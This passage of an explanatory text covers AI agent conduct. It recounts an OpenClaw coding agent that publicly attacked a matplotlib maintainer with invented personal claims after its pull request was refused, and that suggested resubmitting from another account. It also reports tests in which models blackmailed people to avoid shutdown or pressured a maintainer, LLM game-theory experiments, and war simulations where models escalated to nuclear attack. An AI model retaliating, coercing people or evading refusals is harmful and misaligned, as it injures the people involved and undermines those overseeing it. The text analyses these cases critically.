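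The agent also has to refer the task to a person early enough. If the task is due in an hour and a person usually needs 20 minutes to deal with a request, the agent has at most 40 minutes for its own attempts. It should refer the task immediately if delay is dangerous, as with the bleeding patient. People can also be overloaded, as Waymo's remote assistants were in the San Francisco power cut, so the agent should not keep resending its request.

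Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, would give agents more autonomy only where designers have specified a measurable signal, a response to it and a person responsible for referrals. Bai and colleagues say a handover needs a specific recipient, a concrete request, the evidence, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and an acknowledgement. Until the recipient acknowledges the request, the agent should assume nobody has taken over. In the hospital example, it would keep the patient's details safe and try a second named person if the first did not respond.

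## A coding agent whose contribution was refused

In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer rejected it and gave a reason, so the agent didn't have to guess what went wrong, as a program does when its call times out. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on the volunteer.

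The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, is one of matplotlib's maintainers, who decide what goes into the library. Contributors propose a change through a *pull request*, which a maintainer can merge into the code or close. Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) and three follow-up posts. The agent gave its own in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026).

### From pull request to apology

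The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run autonomous agents on their own computers. Its pull request, number 31132, changed how three of matplotlib's files combine arrays of numbers. According to Rathbun, this cut the time for one such operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second.

The task had the label "Good first issue", which matplotlib uses for work reserved for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself, and describing it for a beginner took him longer than making the change would have. Matplotlib also requires every new contribution to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the code. Shambaugh closed the pull request, commenting briefly that the agent was an OpenClaw agent according to its website and that the task was for human contributors.

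The dates below come from the posts and from Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* gives the half-hour gap between the refusal and the agent's reply.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The agent's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, opens |
| 10 February | The agent submits the pull request |
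| 10–11 February | Shambaugh closes it; about 30 minutes later, the agent posts a link to its attack in the same thread |
| 11 February | The agent publishes *Two Hours of War* and, later that day, an apology |
| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first post |
| About 17 February | The agent's operator comes forward anonymously |

In an attack of about 1,100 words, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and it called the refusal discrimination. It had searched his past contributions and found that the project had merged his 25% speed-up, while he had closed the agent's 36% speed-up. It had also looked up personal information about him, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact.

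In its apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent admitted that its response was personal and unfair. It wrote that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits, and that the right reaction to a questionable decision is to ask for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent may not have been able to learn much from the episode. According to its configuration file, it started each session afresh and its files were its memory. A lesson in a blog post would therefore affect its later behaviour only if the agent reread the post or copied the lesson into a file that it did read.

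### What the operator said

The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment to test whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. According to the statement Shambaugh published, it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Scheduled reminders made it check GitHub for mentions, look for projects, submit changes and respond to comments. It also had to blog about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

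The operator described their involvement as "five to ten word replies" with minimal supervision. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent, "you should act more professional". They deny ordering the attack or reading it in advance. (The statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.) They did not explain why they left the agent running for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applies only "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

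Referral had therefore stopped working before the refusal. The agent did report comments to a human, but the human kept handing the decision back.

OpenClaw agents get their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to work things out before asking, and not to stand down if it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh is struck most by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

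"Don't stand down" is a poor instruction for an agent that contributes to other people's projects, because being right doesn't entitle the agent to have its work accepted. Matplotlib could refuse the code even if it was faster, as the agent claimed. The agent's only real rule should arguably have prevented the attack, but it left the model to judge what counts as obnoxious. "Publish nothing about a named person without approval" would be easier to follow and, like a circuit breaker, could be built into the software that carries out the agent's actions.

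### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent.

Much of his evidence counts against the third explanation. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared 8 hours in. The agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could by hand. Their style was typical of a language model, whereas the operator's later statement contained spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

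None of this shows who decided to attack. An operator could have typed a one-line instruction in the half hour after the refusal and left the research and writing to the agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but notes that it is "trivial" to prompt one to do so while staying in full control. In an Actuarial Review interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepts that somebody may have steered the agent part of the time. The attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours.

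Without the third explanation, his estimates give a 79% probability (75/95) that the agent acted alone. The activity log is about equally likely under the two remaining explanations, so it can't change this figure much. To raise it to 95%, he would need evidence that is five times as likely when the agent acts alone as when the operator directs it. A complete log of the operator's messages could provide such evidence, but only the agent's public activity is available.

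The evidence about the operator's role is weaker. The operator denies directing the attack, but somebody who had directed it might deny it too. The agent wrote that it received guidance only afterwards, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to provoke people. *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* (Financial Express, 2026) cites sceptics who took the apology as a sign that somebody was monitoring the agent. Both could be right, since the operator says they read the agent's reports of the criticism and told it to be more professional.

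The 75% leaves open how the personality file became combative. The operator may have written it that way, or the agent may have made it more combative over time, since OpenClaw lets agents edit the file. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that both the operator and the agent contributed.

He also argues that the answer matters little to potential targets, because either way such attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace. It matters more for choosing a safeguard. Requiring the operator's approval before publication would have stopped an agent acting alone, provided the operator read the post and objected, but not an operator who wanted the attack. Being able to trace agents to their operators would help in both cases, but only after the damage was done.

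### A refusal is an answer

Shambaugh read MJ Rathbun's request, rejected it and explained why. Unlike the robot in the corridor, the agent did not have to guess the reason. An agent that treats such a refusal like a timeout will keep trying when it should stop.

The reason also shows what would change the decision, if anything would.

| Reason for refusing a contribution | What the agent can usefully do |
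|---|---|
| The code has an error | Correct it and submit it again |
| Nobody has shown that they understand the code | Ask its operator to review and explain it, or withdraw |
| The task is for human newcomers | Withdraw and choose another task |
| No reason, or an unclear one | Ask once |

The third row applied here. Shambaugh refused the code because of a policy, so a faster version would not have helped. Rathbun complained that there had been "no technical review" and argued that maintainers should judge the code on its merits. That was an argument against the policy, which Shambaugh had only applied.

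A proportionate response would have had up to four steps.

1. Read the reason and the rules behind it. The task's label and discussion were public, so the agent could have learned that the task was for humans before it wrote any code.
2. Ask once, if the reason is unclear or seems to rest on a mistake. Shambaugh told the agent in the thread that a comment asking for an explanation would have been an appropriate first response.
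3. Appeal in the way the project provides, if there is something new to say. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* directs people with questions to a forum called the Contributor incubator.
4. Withdraw, and record the refusal so as not to make the same request again.

MJ Rathbun could have gone straight from the first step to the last, since the reason for the refusal was clear and correct. The agent did consider an appeal, but it put this mildest remedy after the harshest one. *Two Hours of War* lists contacting the other maintainers as a possible next step "if the gatekeeping continues".

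"Ask once" should mean once per rule, because even polite questions take up volunteers' time and agents can produce many of them. Suppose an agent receives 40 refusals a day from eight projects, and each question takes a maintainer 5 minutes to answer (all invented figures). Asking about every refusal would take 200 minutes of the maintainers' time a day. If each project refuses under a single rule, asking once per rule would take 40 minutes in total, and none on later days if the agent remembers the answers.

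Shambaugh also asked agents not to comment on the project's AI policy, which the maintainers were still discussing. An agent that can post hundreds of comments could drown out everyone else in that discussion. The request still seems restrictive, because people can normally object to a rule, and a rule that nobody can challenge may stay in place after the reasons for it have gone. However, the agent's operator can still argue against the policy, under a real name and at human speed.

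### What the attack changed

An appeal is a referral and leaves the maintainer no worse off. The attack was an escalation in the narrow sense because it harmed Shambaugh personally for refusing.

A public complaint can criticise a decision without attacking the person who made it. If a developer writes that matplotlib's policy wastes good code, for example, the maintainers can answer with their reasons. MJ Rathbun's complaint was instead about Shambaugh's character. Shambaugh could not settle the accusations by looking at the code again, and merging it would only have suggested that they were true.

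The attack was also a bad way to get the code merged. Pressure works when the target can avoid harm by complying, but the agent had already published the post and called it a "permanent public record", so Shambaugh could no longer avoid the harm by giving in. At most, the post could warn him or other maintainers against refusing next time. It also gave the maintainers a new reason to refuse, because accepting the code would have shown other agents and their operators that such attacks work.

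After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine to be worth the effort, so they would not have merged the code from anyone. One of Shambaugh's readers objected that a human newcomer's time would then have been wasted too, but a newcomer would still have learned something from the review, which was the purpose of the task. Even if the agent's code had been excellent, it would have had no better justification for the attack.

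The attack persuaded some people. In the thread, the agent's comment received 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki. Elsewhere, about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to its post. Neither figure comes from a representative sample, but the difference suggests that readers who saw only the accusation found it more convincing. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. Even if an agent apologises within a day, it can't withdraw what others have already repeated.

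### Evidence from tests

Shambaugh compares the attack to 2025 tests in which models from the AI company Anthropic tried to avoid a shutdown by threatening to expose extramarital affairs and leaking confidential information. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests show that a model can resort to coercion when someone obstructs it, but a shutdown is a much greater obstacle than a closed pull request. They are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would react badly to an ordinary refusal.

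*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a closer case. An agent under test pressured a real maintainer to approve a change, but the maintainer did not approve it.

AISI urges caution in interpreting this. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' usual safeguards. It found unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 10 of 122 runs and can't say how likely they would be under other conditions. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world and how strongly the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

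AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the intended limits. This only partly explains the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

A final refusal can make a task impossible in the same sense. Under matplotlib's policy, no code that MJ Rathbun wrote could have completed this task. If an operator counts only merged code as success, an agent in that position has no legitimate way to succeed. It would have one if the operator also accepted "refused, with this reason" as a finished task. An experiment could test whether this would make agents less likely to retaliate. It could give the same agent the same refusal many times and vary whether the agent receives a reason, can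 appeal, and may report the refusal as a result.

### How projects changed their rules

Open-source projects had begun to restrict AI contributions before the attack, mainly because agents can write code faster than volunteers can review it. Longterm Wiki gives two examples from early 2026. LLVM, which develops tools for building compilers, required a human in the loop and banned AI tools from tasks meant for newcomers. The cURL project, which develops a data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of low-quality AI submissions. Fedora, Gentoo, Rust and QEMU also have policies on AI contributions.

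Matplotlib warns contributors in its documentation not to submit raw language model output and says it can ban automated accounts, according to Hoodline (2026). Tim Hoffmann, a maintainer, told MJ Rathbun that the person who runs an agent is expected to review its code. This expectation gives the project someone who can answer questions and take responsibility, and it moves some of the checking to the person who chose to run the agent.

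These rules depend on maintainers knowing who or what submitted the code. Shambaugh recognised MJ Rathbun as an agent because its website said so. If disclosure leads to refusal, an operator who cares only about merged code has a reason to hide that an agent wrote it. According to Longterm Wiki, MJ Rathbun itself suggested closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account. Doing so would have ignored the refusal without attacking anybody, and the maintainers might never have noticed.

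Shambaugh wants policies that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. Such rules would be hard to apply to OpenClaw agents, which run on private computers and can use freely available models. A platform such as GitHub could still require agents' accounts to name a responsible person. Projects can also reduce the disadvantage of being open about being an agent by reserving some tasks for agents that declare themselves and have a human reviewer, so that an agent that withdraws from one task can work on another.

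## Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games with mistakes

MJ Rathbun attacked somebody it might have had to deal with again. Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for bad behaviour, and the prospect of punishment can keep both sides cooperative. But if one side punishes the other for an accident, it can start a feud.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies' software agents share a network link. Each can limit its own traffic (cooperate) or send as much as it likes (defect), and they receive these points:

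| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. It differs from the game of chicken, in which an agent does better to yield if the other will not. Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

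If the two agents expect to meet again, each can base its next move on what the other just did. In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament between 14 strategies for the repeated game, most of them from leading game theorists. Anatol Rapoport's entry, *tit for tat*, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

An agent that defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gets 5 points and then 0, instead of the 3 points it would get in each of those rounds by cooperating. If the chance of another round is δ, cooperating is better when 3 + 3δ is greater than 5, so δ must be above two thirds.

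### How one mistake spreads

Tit for tat performs badly when moves sometimes go wrong. *Include noise*, a page in the documentation of a software library named after Axelrod, prints a short match between two tit-for-tat players in which a program occasionally flips a move:

| Round | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |
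| Second player | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |

The first player defects by mistake in round 4. In round 5, the second player copies this defection, while the first copies the second's cooperation from round 4. They then take turns retaliating. In round 8, the second player should cooperate but defects by mistake. Both then defect until another mistake makes one of them cooperate.

The average score follows from how mistakes move the pair between these patterns. A single mistake takes two cooperating players into alternating retaliation. The next mistake is equally likely to take them back to cooperation or on to mutual defection, and from mutual defection, a mistake returns them to alternation. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. They earn an average of 3, 2.5 and 1 points per round in these patterns, so the overall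 average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes eventually score no better than two players who toss coins. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If 1% of moves go wrong, the expected score per round falls from 3 to 2.58 by round 50 and to 2.38 by round 100. At 0.1%, the same decline takes about ten times as long. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

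### Generosity and its limit

Molander's remedy is to cooperate some of the time regardless of what the other player did. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes such strategies with two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the probability q of cooperating after it defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0), unconditional cooperation is (1, 1), and *generous tit for tat* is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1.

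A player that is too generous can be exploited. A generous player responds only to the last move, so an exploiter has only two regular patterns worth trying in a long match.

- It can always defect. It then gets T when the generous player forgives and P otherwise, an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This is less than 3 if q is below 1/2, or in general (R − P)/(T − P).
- It can defect every second round. It gets T when it defects, and when it cooperates in the next round, it gets R if the generous player has forgiven it and S if not. The average is (5 + 3q)/2, which is less than 3 if q is below 1/3, or in general 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

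Both patterns must be unprofitable, so the limit is

min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 evolutionary simulations, strict tit for tat first displaced a population of defectors, and generous strategies then replaced tit for tat.

If both players forgive with probability 1/3, a mistaken defection causes retaliation with probability 2/3, which causes counter-retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of further defections is 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2, provided no new mistakes occur. If the players forgive only 10% of the time, the expected number is 9. Even so, a little forgiveness recovers most of the loss. If 1% of moves go wrong, two players who forgive 10% of the time average 2.91 points in the long run, and two who forgive a third of the time average 2.97.

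Generosity lowers a player's score against an opponent who never cooperates. With q at 1/3, the generous player averages 2/3 of a point per round instead of 1, and the defector averages 2.33.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A second remedy makes the player who caused the problem repair it. A *contrite* player that defects by mistake cooperates in the next round and does not retaliate when the other player punishes it, after which both cooperate again. It still retaliates against unprovoked defections, so an exploiter gains nothing from its contrition.

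The third remedy, *win-stay, lose-shift* (also known as Pavlov), doesn't require tracking who was at fault. A player repeats its move after receiving 5 or 3 points and switches after receiving 1 or 0. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, that player gets 5 points and defects again, while its counterpart gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation in the next round.

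The table compares the three remedies when both players use the same one. Two cooperating players earn 6 points a round between them.

| Strategy of both players | Rounds without mutual cooperation after one mistake | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | All, until the next mistake | 1 per round |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 2 |
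| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 |

The best remedy also depends on the other players' strategies. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three remedies using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful strategies become more common. It used the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament and added random errors. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrition was even better because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

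The payoffs help explain these results. A contrite player can correct only its own mistakes. If its partner defects by accident and then answers the retaliation with another defection, as strict tit for tat does, the feud continues. A generous player can end feuds that either side started. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round against a player that always defects, so the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

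Contrition also requires the players to agree on who made the mistake. Suppose A limits its traffic, but B's monitoring wrongly registers a defection. B retaliates and expects A to accept this. A knows that it cooperated, so it sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates too. Each now regards the other as the offender, so neither shows contrition. Generosity still works because it doesn't depend on who was at fault. An agent that can't compare its records with its counterpart's should therefore rely on generosity, while agents with a shared log can use contrition.

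### Penalties that start small

Generous tit for tat treats the hundredth defection like the first, but communities that share a resource often treat repeated offences differently. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that manage fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. In the groups that had lasted, rule-breakers typically faced *graduated sanctions*, which depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting plants on common land out of season might demand only some sake, while serious offenders could be ostracised.

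Ostrom argued that a heavy fine for someone in unusual difficulty could cause resentment and make that person less willing to follow the rules. A small penalty still shows the offender that somebody is watching, and reassures everyone else that others are complying too. Her evidence comes from case studies, so it can't establish that graduated sanctions made these communities last. Communities with strong mutual trust may have needed only light penalties.

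The prisoner's dilemma has a similar strategy, called Gradual. As Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) describe it in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Gradual responds to a defection by defecting as many times as the other player has defected so far, then cooperates twice to offer peace. A first mistake therefore draws only one defection, and the punishment grows if the other player keeps defecting. But Gradual never resets its count. If a partner defects by mistake once every hundred rounds, the tenth mistake draws ten defections, although the partner has behaved no worse than before. A designer who copied the strategy should let old defections expire.

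### Getting out of mutual defection

Two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting can't return to cooperation without a mistake. The psychologist Charles Osgood addressed the human version of this problem in 1962, when he proposed a way for the United States to reduce tension with the Soviet Union. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. In outline, one side should

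1. announce a small concession in advance and explain that it is meant to reduce tension;
2. make the concession on schedule, in a way the other side can verify;
3. invite a concession in return without demanding one;
4. continue with further small steps for a while, even if the other side does not respond; and
5. make larger concessions if the other side reciprocates, and respond to exploitation only as strongly as needed to restore the balance.

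No step should leave the side taking it unable to defend itself. In the game above, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0 points, 1 less than if both had defected. A player who takes four unanswered steps therefore loses 4 points. Two rounds of restored cooperation make up that loss, since each is worth 2 points more than mutual defection.

The announcement matters because an isolated cooperative move could look like a mistake or a trick. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of the scheme in laboratory games where participants played against opponents whose moves the experimenters controlled. Participants cooperated more when their opponents announced conciliatory moves and then made them. Lindskold's 1978 review of the research found support for most of Osgood's recommendations. These experiments are better evidence of how individuals respond to announcements than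 of how governments do, because the participants risked very little.

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a possible real example. In June of that year, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not resume such tests as long as other states also held back. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning them. But the three countries had been negotiating a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides a strong reason to compromise, so it is hard to tell how much Kennedy's announcement contributed.

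### Do language models forgive?

Language models are trained on text about tit for tat, but they don't necessarily use it. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a program in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The program defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the other nine.

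This earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with 72 if it had returned to cooperation, so it was good play against a program that never retaliates. The counterpart got 10 points instead of 82. GPT-4 also understood the situation well enough to defect in every round when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect only once. It remained unforgiving when they reworded the prompts. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found something similar in the older models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. In conditions that discouraged cooperation, they started out trusting and then mostly defected, much like *grim trigger*, a strategy that never cooperates again after one defection.

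Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes made it cooperate again. People react the same way. Designers can easily add this information, and it is true in most real systems. Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In games with 195 people, this slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to the people's scores.

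Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models compete with classic strategies in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions across seven tournaments. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. In the tournament with three companies' models, the models differed widely in how often they cooperated after a defection. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows what a player who always defected would earn per round in a long match.

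| Model | Cooperates after the other player exploited it | Cooperates after both defected | Average for a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 1.57 |

Claude 3 Haiku was therefore slightly too forgiving, since a constant defector could earn more against it than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. It still did well, growing from four copies to five, probably because few of its opponents tried to exploit it consistently.

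The models also differed in whether they adjusted their play when a match was likely to end soon. In one tournament, the chance of another round was 25%, far below the two thirds needed to make cooperation with tit for tat worthwhile. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and was eliminated.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call another tournament noisy because they kept putting a random player back into it. Both models forgave more often there, and generous tit for tat grew from two copies to four while strict tit for tat stayed at two. However, a random player is different from a cooperative partner that occasionally makes a mistake, they ran each tournament only once, and the models are now old.

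### Apologies between newer models

An apology could show that a defection was a mistake, if the agent then behaves accordingly. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested this with four newer models in *From Apology to Action* (2026). They told two copies of the same model how a round had supposedly ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed both decisions to both copies, and asked for their next moves. The table covers cases in which one copy had exploited the other and then apologised.

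| Model | Exploiter cooperates next | Exploited copy cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised in this situation and then cooperated, which is how a contrite player starts. But the exploited copy of Gemini retaliated more than half the time. A contrite player would accept the retaliation and keep cooperating, but the experiment ended after one move, so it didn't test whether Gemini would. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after mutual defection, both sides then cooperated almost every time. An apology with no effect on the payoffs may therefore help these models escape mutual defection, where two tit-for-tat players would stay stuck.

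Mistral's apologies meant much less. It usually apologised even when it was the one exploited. In 30 such trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected. An agent should therefore judge a counterpart's apology by what that counterpart did after its earlier apologies.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also let agents compensate the other side by taking on some of its penalty. After one-sided defection, both agents cooperated following apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not following those from Claude and Mistral. The models chose whether to apologise and compensate, so these results don't show that either action caused the cooperation. The prompts also described the defection as a choice rather than an accident.

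### Late and false information

Communication delays can make a counterpart that retaliates look patient. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of GPT-5-mini agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents played for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its move every second, but the other agent saw the change 0 to 20 seconds later.

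Mutual cooperation was highest without a delay. It fell substantially with delays of 5 or 10 seconds and partly recovered with delays of 15 or 20. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its counterpart was patient and wanted to keep cooperating, and then defected. The retaliation may not have arrived yet. The agents' prompts mentioned the delay, but this did not prevent the mistake.

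Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower retaliation. With long delays, fewer exchanges of retaliation and counter-retaliation fit into a trial. Another possible reason is that the agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history. At a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection could have disappeared from that record before the response to it arrived. With ten trials per condition and one set of personality instructions for all agents, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

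A designer can prevent some of this by making an agent wait at least one full round trip before interpreting a lack of response. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof that players can sustain cooperation despite delayed observations if they wait long enough before reacting.

Agents do not necessarily cooperate more when they have more information about the past. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, and reported that seeing more rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) found that models in repeated games cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history yet. Letting the models vote on contracts led to more cooperation, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all of them to cooperate. A contract helps because it changes the payoffs, so agents do not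 have to decide whether a defection deserves retaliation.

Few of these experiments test the original problem, in which a cooperative move occasionally turns into a defection by accident. For example, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15, but its agents could exchange messages and their moves were always carried out as chosen. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closer, with a group game in which a program corrupts some agents' reported choices and the other agents don't know whose. A direct test would flip 1% of moves in long matches between current models and count the further defections after each flip. Two further defections per flip would match the most generous safe version of tit for tat.

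Such a test should also vary the wording of the prompts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes keeping the payoffs fixed while changing the agents' personas, the instructions and the format of the history. If a model forgives under one description of the game but not another, its forgiveness rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real dispute.

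### Where the theory stops applying

To use the strategies in this section, an agent needs to know what the other player did. A counterpart that sends no reply has neither cooperated nor defected, so the agent has to decide how to count the silence. If it treats every timeout as a defection, and 5% of cooperative replies arrive after the timeout, it creates a noise level of 5%. Two tit-for-tat agents with that rule would soon be retaliating against each other because of a slow network. An agent should therefore repeat the request or check the connection before it punishes silence.

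Retaliation also works only if the two sides keep meeting. A driver who forces a robotaxi to brake may never encounter that car again, so braking hard in front of them in return would teach the driver nothing and endanger both. A fleet could keep records of individual drivers and retaliate later, but this would amount to a private system of punishment on public roads.

Finally, the theory assumes that players survive each round. In the game above, an agent that is exploited once loses 3 points compared with mutual cooperation, and a few good rounds can make up for that. If it lost 1,000 points (an invented figure), it would need 500 rounds of mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection to recover. After the two aircraft collided at Überlingen, there was no later round in which forgiveness could help. When a single move can be fatal, an agent should first limit how much harm that move can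 do, as Osgood tried to do by keeping each concession small.

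## Language models in simulated international crises

In a nuclear crisis, a single move can be fatal, and a government sees what its rival does without knowing whether it was intentional. To study how language models handle such crises, researchers have had them play the governments in simulations.

### How a simulated crisis works

The main simulations follow roughly the same cycle:

1. Each model reads a description of its state, its rivals, the crisis and everyone's past actions.
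2. It writes down its private reasoning and picks an action from a fixed list.
3. All states move at the same time.
4. The program works out the consequences and shows everyone's actions, but not the reasoning behind them.

The list is usually an *escalation ladder*, an idea from the strategist Herman Kahn, whose rungs run from mild diplomatic steps to nuclear war.

### Eight nations and fourteen days

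In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated interactions among eight imaginary nations. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns of one day each. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 simulations.

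They gave every action a number of points: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation's *escalation score* for a turn is the sum, so one act each of de-escalation, posturing and non-violent escalation gives −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. These are the results from the neutral starting point:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear attacks | Average escalation score |
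|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Rivera and colleagues conclude that all five models tended to escalate. For every model in every starting scenario, the average escalation score was higher at the end than at the beginning, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. The largest increase was GPT-3.5's in the neutral scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. All models also built up their armed forces.

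The score depends partly on how many actions a model takes. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, partly because it took about three times as many actions. The percentages are therefore a better guide to danger than the score.

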